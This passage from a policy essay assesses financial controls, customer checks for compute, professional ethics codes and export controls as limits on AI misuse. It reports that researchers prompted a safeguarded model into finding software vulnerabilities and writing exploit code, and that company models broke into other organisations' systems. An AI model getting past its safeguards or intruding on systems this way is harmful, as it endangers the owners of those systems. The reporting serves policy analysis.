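Seizures may be a poor measure of success. Judge and Kashyap argue that a useless system could still seize large sums if crime were rampant, while a very good one would seize little because criminals would have given up. They look instead at whether investigators use what banks send them. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at the six agencies that use the data most, 72% said they had used it in existing cases. The tax service's criminal investigators reported that in more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution, a bank or similar firm had filed a report connected with the main suspect. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many tax suspects would appear in the files even if the files had led nobody to them. Financial firms filed 3.6 million suspicious activity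 reports in 2022, up from about 60,000 in 1996, and they also report every large cash transaction.

Controls can also make crime more expensive even when no money is seized. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) draws on accounts that Dutch police seized from six cash-smuggling operations between 2003 and 2011. Carrying drug money to Colombia in couriers' luggage cost 10–15% of its value, against perhaps 0.5% for a bank transfer. The researchers who analysed the accounts were less sure than Moneyness that bank controls explained the use of couriers. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, conclude that the system works poorly but does help the police. Their abstract, reproduced in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), reports no evidence that laundering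 is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. That is compatible with the Dutch figures, since controls may have raised the cost decades ago and changed it little since.

A 15% surcharge matters to a drug trafficker, who wants to make a profit, but hardly matters to someone planning an attack on a budget of a few thousand dollars. Controls on money are most likely to help against AI misuse by aiding investigators, though much of that help comes after the harm is done.

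Controls on money can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, Tucker describes a Maryland retiree whose bank closed her account after a suspicious $10,000 deposit in her name. She was a victim of identity theft and needed 16 months and a lawyer to clear herself. Reuter told Tucker that banks also close the accounts of foreign students because it is easier than investigating them. An AI or cloud company that faced penalties for accepting the wrong customer would have the same reason to turn away customers who were hard to check.

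### Cutting off a platform's payments

Companies that process card payments have already forced one large AI site to change what it hosts. Civitai, where people share image models, had about 3 million registered users by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Users could post paid requests, most often for small add-on files that steer a model towards content it had not learned to produce. Of the 4,847 requests the researchers collected from October 2023 to January 2025, 323 were for images of real people, and 289 of those targeted women. Civitai banned requests for images of real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them.

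Pressure over payments had more effect. Civitai first banned depictions of incest and self-harm, among other things, and stopped users earning money from images of real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. This didn't satisfy its processor. On 20 May, Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) announced that card payments would end, and the processor then left a day early. On 22 May Civitai said it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocuous ones, because specialist payment firms required this before they would continue talks, according to its *Policy Update* (2025). Civitai also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so payment pressure wasn't the only cause. But a rival site, Tensor.Art,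 restricted similar material under the same pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes.

Civitai could remove the files only from its own site. Users organised an archiving effort and uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Copies on people's own computers also still work (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025). By October 2025, Civitai was accepting card payments again on a separate site without explicit content, while its original site still offered explicit images (Civitai, 2025).

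The processor had leverage because Civitai was a company with running costs and customers who paid by card. A processor has no such leverage over someone who shares files for free. Processors are also inconsistent about which businesses they refuse. 404 Media found that another processor, Stripe, did business with Civitai even though Stripe's published policy excluded adult content.

### Sanctions on people and firms

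A payment processor can choose to drop a customer, but sanctions require every bank and company in a country to do so. When the US Treasury adds a person to its sanctions list, it freezes their property and forbids Americans to deal with them. Americans therefore can't sell that person an AI account or move their money.

The Treasury has used this power against at least one group that misused AI. In December 2024 it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it linked to Russian military intelligence, over disinformation about the American election. According to the Treasury, the group used generative AI to produce false news stories quickly and kept the tools on its own server so that foreign hosting companies could not block it. The group was therefore already avoiding many of the companies that must comply with sanctions.

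Sanctions do more damage to people with wealth abroad. Judge and Kashyap report that by March 2023 the United States and its allies had blocked more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets, with banks relying on existing checks. A person who rents a model for a month has nothing comparable to lose. Officials also have to identify misusers before they can list them, so a first-time attacker working alone will not be on any list. Sanctions are probably more useful against firms that serve many misusers, such as sellers of stolen accounts, because if customers can find these firms, investigators can too.

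### What a payment reveals

Much misuse involves sums too small to attract a bank's attention. Buyers on Civitai paid an average of $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for others, according to Ghosh and colleagues, who treat these as minimum figures because some buyers paid extra outside the site. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold Congress has not changed since 1970. A card payment to an AI company shows the bank an amount, a date and the company's name. These details are the same whether the customer is a student or someone planning a poisoning, and a free account involves no payment.

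In other cases the payment can be traced, but only to someone other than the person using the model. When someone steals a password or an access key, the bill goes to its owner, a real customer who has passed every check. The owner may eventually query the bill, but by then the thief has used the model. A reseller buys access in bulk and sells it on, so the AI company and its bank see one commercial customer and not the people using the model.

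Cryptocurrency lets a buyer pay without a bank. FinCEN announced in 2013 that its existing rules covered virtual currencies, but Judge and Kashyap report that compliance seems to have stayed low for years, probably because the authorities did little to enforce the rules. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transfer, so investigators can sometimes trace a payment later if the coins pass through an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

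A very large computing bill is much easier to see. When Egan and Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), the estimated cost of training GPT-4 was $50 million. A buyer on that scale needs thousands of scarce chips connected together and usually has to negotiate with a sales team, which may already check that the buyer can pay. Cloud companies also bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out how much computation a customer has bought without looking at their data.

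### Customer checks for computing power

Egan and Heim, then at Harvard and the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted the US government to require know-your-customer checks from cloud companies and other sellers of computing power. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in total computing operations, starting at about the amount that went into training GPT-4 or Claude 2, and reviews it regularly.
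2. Each cloud company adds up the chip-hours a customer buys and gets a warning at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before the customer crosses it, the company collects proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and a statement of purpose, and verifies identities against government registries. A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.
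4. The company keeps watching for changes, such as use that looks like training when the customer had said it would only run models.
5. It reports customers who fit a government profile of high risk, for instance because nobody can tell where their funding comes from, and refuses those whom the rules exclude.

The obvious way to evade the threshold is to split a project among several accounts or cloud companies. Bank customers split their cash transactions in the same way once they knew about the $10,000 limit, a practice called structuring, which Congress then made a crime. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information to detect split projects, although competition law may restrict this. They also expect few customers to use an amount of computing power near the threshold, because most need far less and a handful need far more. The statement of purpose is a weaker safeguard,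 since cloud companies promise their customers privacy and some have made it technically impossible to look at a customer's data.

A more serious limit on the scheme's ability to stop misuse is that it covers building powerful models, not using them. Egan and Heim acknowledge this, and add that smaller specialised models, which fall far below the threshold, already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Their scheme might reveal a front company training a frontier model for a hostile army, but not a gang using somebody else's model. Training also becomes more efficient over time, so the government would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch the same capabilities, and this would catch more ordinary customers.

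The United States came closest to such a scheme in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The rule would have covered foreign customers of any size, including those who bought through foreign resellers, but not Americans. The identity checks stemmed from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to defend against hackers. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. That duty rested on an order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks did not depend on Biden's order, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule. An export rule of November 2026 applies to chip suppliers instead, who are expected to ask foreign data centres how they check their customers, according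 to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

### The case against customer checks

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued against spreading these checks across the AI industry. It divided the case for them into eight premises and disputed all but the first, that Americans are generally free to do business and keep what records they like.

The second premise is that certain kinds of transaction are especially risky. Cato doubts that regulators can tell risky cybersecurity work from routine work, and expects firms to leave the field to avoid scrutiny, which would weaken everyone's defences. An AI company that had to check everyone who asked about hacking would face this problem, but Egan and Heim's threshold avoids it by counting computing operations, whatever their purpose.

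The third is that milder measures are inadequate. Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger network security, and it rightly complains that nobody has tested these properly. But penalties deter only people who think the police can identify them, and customer records are one way to identify them.

Supporters assume, fourth, that knowing more about customers leads to timely enforcement. Cato disputes this with figures from a single year, in which bank reporting cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax service. That count excludes investigations by other agencies that use the reports, and the government survey found heavy use at all six agencies it covered. Even so, a company that is penalized for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer will report far too much.

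Cato's best argument is against the fifth premise, that a company can detect the dangerous customers precisely. A tester working for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware gang might type the same request to map a network. If the AI company asks who they are, the tester will answer honestly and the criminal will lie, so the check selects "for candor, more so than criminality". But when the requests are identical, only information about the users can distinguish them, and a hospital can confirm that it hired a tester. Such verification is slow and costs money. It catches some liars, but not people who switch to an open-weight model on their own computer.

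The sixth premise is that companies will not collect needless information or misuse what they have. Cato warns that logs of security work would show a thief which firms are probing which systems, and that researchers would stop asking questions if officials might read them. The worry about theft is supported by a case from banking. Judge and Kashyap recount that in 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 leaked FinCEN documents, mostly suspicious activity reports. Billing records and company registrations would reveal far less than logs of what customers asked.

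The last two premises are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. Cato replies that American subpoenas have little force abroad, and that understaffed agencies may pursue start-ups instead, which would benefit the largest AI companies. But a supplier does not need a subpoena to refuse a foreign customer, and a high threshold would spare most start-ups. The refusal is harder to defend if the customer never learns the reason, as often happens when banks close accounts.

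Cato accepts customer checks when an AI company gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. Egan and Heim take a similar position and would check a small number of customers buying something exceptional. Such customers are the easiest to check, but most misusers do not need anything exceptional, because they can get help from an existing model for the price of a subscription.

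## Do professional codes of ethics restrain anyone?

Professional codes probably restrain some people some of the time, but there is little evidence that reading one changes what anyone does. Codes can limit a misuser's access to skill, a link in the acquisition chain that financial controls don't affect. A misuser who lacks skill may ask an expert for help, follow a method that an expert has published, or make a request that an expert finds odd. A code may lead the expert to refuse, to leave out a dangerous detail, or to report the request. It doesn't bind people outside the profession, because they never agreed to it.

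Locks and guards do little against insiders. The Arms Control Association's *Preventing the Misuse of Pathogens* points out that a trusted scientist can carry a tiny sample out of a laboratory and grow more of it later, so security ultimately depends on the integrity of the staff. An engineer with access to model weights is in a similar position. According to the same article, after South Africa closed Project Coast, the apartheid government's biological weapons programme, in 1993, some of its scientists secretly kept virulent strains and tried to sell cultures of deadly pathogens to the United States. A code would probably not have stopped them, because codes mostly help people who want to behave well and are unsure how, or who need support in saying no.

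AI may also make professional codes matter less. Someone who once needed a microbiologist's help can now get part of it from a model, without giving a microbiologist the chance to refuse. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines how developers write ethical expectations into the files that instruct AI coding agents. But whoever runs the agent controls those files, so someone who wants to misuse it can leave those expectations out.

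### What the codes ask for

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, adopted its current code in 2018. Chemists from more than twenty countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015 to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. Universities in Tianjin and Baltimore worked with a network of science academies on biosecurity guidelines, which China and Pakistan presented to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention in *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022). The code most relevant to AI misuse is Responsible AI x Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments* (2024). By April 2025, 186 researchers who use AI to design proteins had signed it.

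| Code | Whom it addresses | What it asks about misuse | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACM code | All computing professionals, though only members commit to it | Report signs of risk; use your own ethical judgement before taking on work; consider not building a system if misuse is predictable | ACM, against members only; expulsion at most |
| Hague guidelines | Anyone trained in chemistry or handling chemicals | Protect chemicals and equipment from theft and diversion; report misuse to the authorities | Nobody directly; employers can put such rules in contracts |
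| Tianjin guidelines | Biologists, their managers, funders and institutions | Consider misuse at every stage of research; weigh benefit against harm when publishing | Nobody directly; institutions and governments may adopt them |
| Protein-design commitments | Scientists who sign | Buy DNA only from companies that screen orders; test software before release; report concerning research | Nobody; signatories decide how to carry them out |

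The Tianjin guidelines are the mildest of the four, since they do not ask scientists to report colleagues. The Hague guidelines do, and they cover the misuse of knowledge as well as of chemicals. Their drafters meant other organisations to build them into their own codes. *International Chemical Trade Association Endorses Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2022), from the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, reports that an association of chemical traders has endorsed them, as a scientific union and an industry council had already done. The traders' endorsement may be the most useful, because traders see orders from strangers, which university chemists rarely do.

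The commitment to buy only screened DNA differs from the rest because an outsider could check it against a laboratory's invoices. Nobody can audit a promise to conduct research for the benefit of society. The commitment also gives DNA companies a commercial reason to screen, since those that don't will lose the signatories as customers. The signatories were more cautious about restricting their own software. They agreed to limit the release of a system with serious risks they could not resolve, but declared that the benefits of openly sharing methods strongly outweigh the potential risks. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) calls the commitments a crucial first step, but argues under the heading "necessary but insufficient" that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary agreements alone. Two of its authors had signed the statement as supporters.

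Parts of the ACM code are stronger than its reputation suggests. ACM (2018) tells professionals to reassess a system frequently, or not deploy it, if they cannot reliably predict its future risks. Read literally, that covers every frontier model, but how the code applies depends heavily on the reader's judgement. In one of ACM's worked examples, a security team writes a worm to destroy the network of a hosting company that shelters criminals and ignores every request to stop. ACM finds this compatible with the code if the team has tried other approaches and limits the damage to innocent customers, but admits that a vigilante might cite the example as a precedent.

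### Nothing to take away

Doctors and lawyers generally need a licence to practise, and a regulator or court can take it away. Nobody needs a licence to write software or train a model, so a developer whom ACM expels can keep doing the same work.

The ACM enforcement procedure is also slow and mostly private. A complaint must normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation, and the chair of the ethics committee can decline to pursue it. If the case reaches a hearing before ACM's full council, three-quarters of all council members must vote for any penalty. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include a ban on publishing in ACM's journals. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting of the 2018 code, said that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous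 version, but that "it didn't happen a lot". He said the aim now was to talk with people and help them repair any harm.

If AI engineers needed a licence to work, a regulator could revoke it. That threat might deter an employee from selling model weights or helping a suspicious client, but the requirement would also shut out many self-taught programmers.

### Testing the ACM code

The best-known experiment on whether a code of ethics changes professional decisions found no effect. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the others were told that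 it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. They then considered 11 dilemmas, most adapted from posts on a programmers' forum or from news stories, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

The researchers compared the two groups' answers on each dilemma, separately for students and professionals, and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Web logs showed which students had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page about the company, and excluding the few who had done neither did not change this result.

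*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) goes too far in concluding from this experiment that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero". On the dilemma about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two actions, against 59% of those who did not. Among students the figures were 79% and 68%. These gaps may well be due to chance, since there were 22 comparisons and some of the other gaps were just as wide. But with only about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points, which would be worthwhile because a code costs almost nothing to hand out.

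The design also made an effect harder to find. The comparison group had just heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code's text adds to that message. McNamara and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample was small and that they recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. The choice of dilemmas is a bigger problem for applying the study to AI misuse. They concerned matters such as user data, intellectual property and code quality, and nobody had to decide whether to help a stranger with something that could kill people. Most programmers would presumably refuse such a request whether or not they had read the ACM's code.

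Earlier research, mostly outside computing, had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect. In a 1996 study more closely related to misuse, Susan Harrington found that codes did little to prevent information-systems staff from breaking into computers, writing viruses or committing bank fraud. People's tendency to deny responsibility for their actions had a larger effect.

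Many developers have never come across the code. Only 51 of the 105 professionals in the experiment had heard of ACM, and 39 knew it had a code. A news story may discourage misconduct more effectively. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. None of them said they would build similar software, while the other students were more likely to say they would. However, the experimenters did not assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already be more scrupulous.

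Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with staff at AI companies. The available evidence comes from surveys of how people regard ethical principles, and it suggests that knowing the principles is easier than applying them. *Ethics by Configuration* cites a survey of 100 AI practitioners, most of whom were familiar with AI ethics but had trouble applying it. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), which surveyed 217 software practitioners, notes that earlier studies often found that codes lacked practical guidance. It adds that this lets companies use ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything.

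### Biologists know more about safety than misuse

Life scientists have had far longer to consider that others might misuse their work, and governments and the Red Cross have promoted codes to them since the early 2000s, with discouraging results. The 2016 article *Microorganisms* reports that a decade of surveys and studies had generally found low awareness of biosecurity, partly because university courses seldom cover it.

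*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions that Swiss researchers held with more than 40 life scientists, which showed why a code might not help. Awareness of potential misuse was limited except among people working with dangerous pathogens or synthetic biology, and only a small minority routinely considered how others might misuse their research. Most participants believed that scientists owe society more than the law requires and that scientists are the best judges of the risks. They were therefore sceptical of formal controls of any kind, including codes written by scientists. They suggested a one-sentence pledge instead, similar to the Hippocratic oath.

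American scientists have been more favorable toward self-regulation. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) found signs of considerable support for oversight that the scientific community designs and runs itself. But scientists who support self-regulation may not practice it. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) surveyed 127 researchers at a prestigious American university who manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They felt responsible for managing the risks of their work and were broadly positive about their efforts, but most fell short of what was expected of them. Researchers like these are unlikely to seek out a code, because they think they already meet its requirements.

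Sue Meek, who chaired a workshop on dual-use biology in Zagreb in 2018, concluded that there is no point in introducing a code if the organisation does not consider compliance important (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018, *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*).

### Grounds for saying no

Defenders of codes can accept most of this evidence and reply that codes work indirectly. In Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, recalled a young programmer's response to the 2018 code: "Now I know what to tell my boss". The programmer already knew the request was wrong, but could now cite the code rather than a personal scruple. An experiment that asks people privately what they would do cannot detect this effect, because it does not involve persuading a boss.

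One anecdote from the code's sponsor is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Its limit is that a manager can give the work to someone else. Refusals stop a project only if nearly everyone with the necessary skill refuses, whereas one person can report it. At Volkswagen, according to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers objected to managers about the emissions software but did not go to the authorities, and the cars went on polluting. A code that encourages outside reporting should therefore do more good than one that only supports refusal, provided people have somewhere to report and some protection from dismissal. Whistleblower laws give that protection only to some. ACM goes fairly far in supporting outside reporting. It accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act, but warns that careless reports can do harm.

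Codes can also gain force when an organisation that controls something researchers need adopts their principles. Revill and colleagues note that journal publishers have added biosecurity to their review of manuscripts and that some funders consider possible misuse before awarding money. A biologist who has never read a code may still have to answer an editor's questions about biosecurity. This works less well in AI, where researchers can post papers, software and model weights online without a journal's approval.

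### Disclosure at AI companies

A publication decision in October 2025 shows the norm working well. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that DNA companies' screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, they worked with makers of the software on a fix. They also left the most sensitive data and methods with a biosecurity organisation that vets people who ask for access. Responsible AI x Biodesign lists two of the Microsoft scientists, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, as signatories of its commitments. But the project began in 2023, before the commitments existed, so signing them can't be what made the team careful at the start, and it's more likely that the same attitudes led to both.

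Professional staff can also approve things that outsiders find indefensible. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. This was a failure of product policy and involved no misuser, but it shows that review by a company's own professionals can fail to stop harmful decisions.

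OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but these disclosures are weak evidence that professional codes restrain anyone. The companies made the announcements themselves, and they had legal and commercial reasons to do so before their victims did. Better evidence would be a case in which an employee cited a professional duty and stopped a misuser by refusing to help or by reporting the misuse. Such cases may exist without becoming public, since an engineer who turns down a suspicious client has no reason to announce it.

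## What do transfer restrictions reach?

Transfer restrictions mainly hinder companies from rival states in buying large numbers of advanced chips. They work less well for models, because customers can use a model online without a shipment, and they hardly affect a small group that can get what it needs at home. Unlike a breach of a professional code, exporting without a required licence can bring heavy fines for a company and prison for its staff.

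### The four factors in a licence decision

A company that wants to sell a controlled item abroad applies to a licensing office. For most dual-use goods in the United States, that office is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Hyuk Kim's article *Artificial Intelligence*, on how states carry out Resolution 1540, lists four factors that officials weigh: the item's potential in weapons, its destination, its stated end use and its end user. Usually no single factor decides the case. A precision machine tool, for example, can cut turbine blades or parts for a uranium centrifuge. Few officials would worry about an order from an established engine maker, but the same order from a trading company with no factory would probably raise concern, even if both buyers stated the same end use.

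Kim argues that AI weakens the first three factors. AI is hard to define as an item because it resembles a field of study more than a product, and export lists mostly cover it when someone combines it with something already listed. For example, ordinary software that spots faults in factory machinery becomes a concern for export officials if an engineer adapts it for equipment that produces controlled nuclear material.

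In January 2020 the United States tried to list one kind of AI software directly, in an interim rule on programs that analyse satellite images. One criterion was that the program used a deep convolutional neural network, trained on positive and negative examples, to find an object. Such networks are widely used to sort all kinds of images. American companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that the rule described a common technique and so gave them no way to tell a dangerous program from a harmless one.

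Officials can learn less from the stated end use than they once could because a buyer can retrain a model after the sale. Kim cites a study in which researchers retrained a surveillance model, first trained on daytime colour images, to detect people at night. They used only infrared images and none of the original data. A buyer could do much the same to make a civilian drone's software recognise military targets. Destination also matters less because software can be emailed and a buyer can rent the latest chips through the cloud without importing any.

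That leaves the end user as the main sign of risk, but front companies exist to hide who the end user is. Governments also disagree about which users are dangerous, apart from well-known terrorist groups, and Kim fears that these disputes could shift the focus of Resolution 1540 from non-state actors to states. The argument applies much better to software than to chips, because officials can define a chip by its speed, count the crates and sometimes visit the building where the chips are supposed to be.

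### Chips and rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced AI chips under the American controls of October 2022 could apparently still rent them. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports to third countries of chips meant "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered a Chinese company renting time on chips in Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

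A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

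A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives roughly 760 chips, close to TechCrunch's figure of 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats.

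For a frontier developer, 750 chips is a modest number. At 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a reasonable rate for training, they would take about thirteen months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26.

A customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its rentals across several data centres that share work as one network. The rule also applies after chips are sold, so a data centre that bought them for local customers needs a licence if it later rents them above the limit to a Chinese company. Operators who were already doing this have 90 days to get one. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the company files a notice with BIS.

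BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them (National Law Review, 2026). If the data centre won't provide this information, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Suppliers therefore gain nothing by not asking, but the checks still depend on documents that a well-prepared front company can produce.

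The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports each month on the parties, their parent companies, the product and the quantity.

The new rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce. That rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on chips and added a control on the model weights of certain advanced closed models. American export law therefore no longer has a specific entry for model weights, though it is now beginning to regulate the renting of the chips that run them.

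The new rule's restrictions on renting may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, a position that surprised many companies that had built businesses on them.

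### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Smugglers have widely evaded even the older and simpler ban on shipping chips to China. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that in one operation the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips bound for China and other restricted places. In a far larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with sending about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Supermicro, which prosecutors did not charge, says it was a victim, and the co-founder's trial will not start before March 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces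 DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*.

Nobody knows what share of smugglers the authorities catch. More charges could mean better enforcement, more smuggling or both.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that began as part of a Chinese gaming business, apparently kept receiving chips for more than a year while under suspicion. It bought nearly $5 billion of Nvidia chips and equipment in three years, according to International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*. Nearly $2 billion of the chips went into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely, a practice most people in the trade then thought was legal. American officials suspect other chips went to China itself, which would have been a crime without a licence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and American authorities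 have announced no charges against it.

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia says it blocked sales to Megaspeed that month. A Malaysian subsidiary still received large shipments for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. Its top lawyer, Tim Teter, told Congress on 2 December 2026 that he may not have informed Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia about the block, so some of them may have kept selling to Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), which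 draws on a committee summary, reports that he also dated the block to October 2025, four months later than the company does.

The government was slow as well. In the weeks after Teter called the head of BIS about the case in 2025, the bureau's investigators had to send every request to Nvidia through him or get his approval, according to a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its work. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had for months supported putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, the American register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain technologies. Commerce added it only on 23 November 2026, according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026).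 By then the case had become a public scandal over a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Singapore's inquiry found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

Jensen Huang had denied that buyers were diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 1 December he accepted under oath that some chips had gone there, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Nvidia's defence is that the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. BIS can give such a warning, without first publishing a rule, in an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it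 needs a licence for a particular customer or item. Nvidia says it received no such letter about Megaspeed. Anthropic received one in June 2026, three days after it released a new model.

### The directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive telephoned the administration on 11 June, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, and the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon.

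In his letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever they were, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited legal powers over emerging technologies and over items that might reach a hostile state's military intelligence. Anthropic understood the concern to be the bypass, but a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. There was also a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it, according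 to Hoefer (2026) in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off every customer, including Americans.

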